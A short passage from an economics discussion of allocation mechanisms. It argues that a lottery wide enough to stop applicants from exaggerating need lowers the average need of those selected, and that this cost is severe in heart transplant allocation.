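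A lottery also becomes less attractive as the prize grows. If a place were worth 100 units instead of 20, the planner could stop all exaggeration only by spreading the lottery over the entire range of scores, with the chance of a place rising by one percentage point for each additional point of score. The average need of those who get a place would then fall from 75 to 66.7. A heart can be worth a patient's life, so a lottery wide enough to remove the temptation to exaggerate would often pass over the patients most likely to die.
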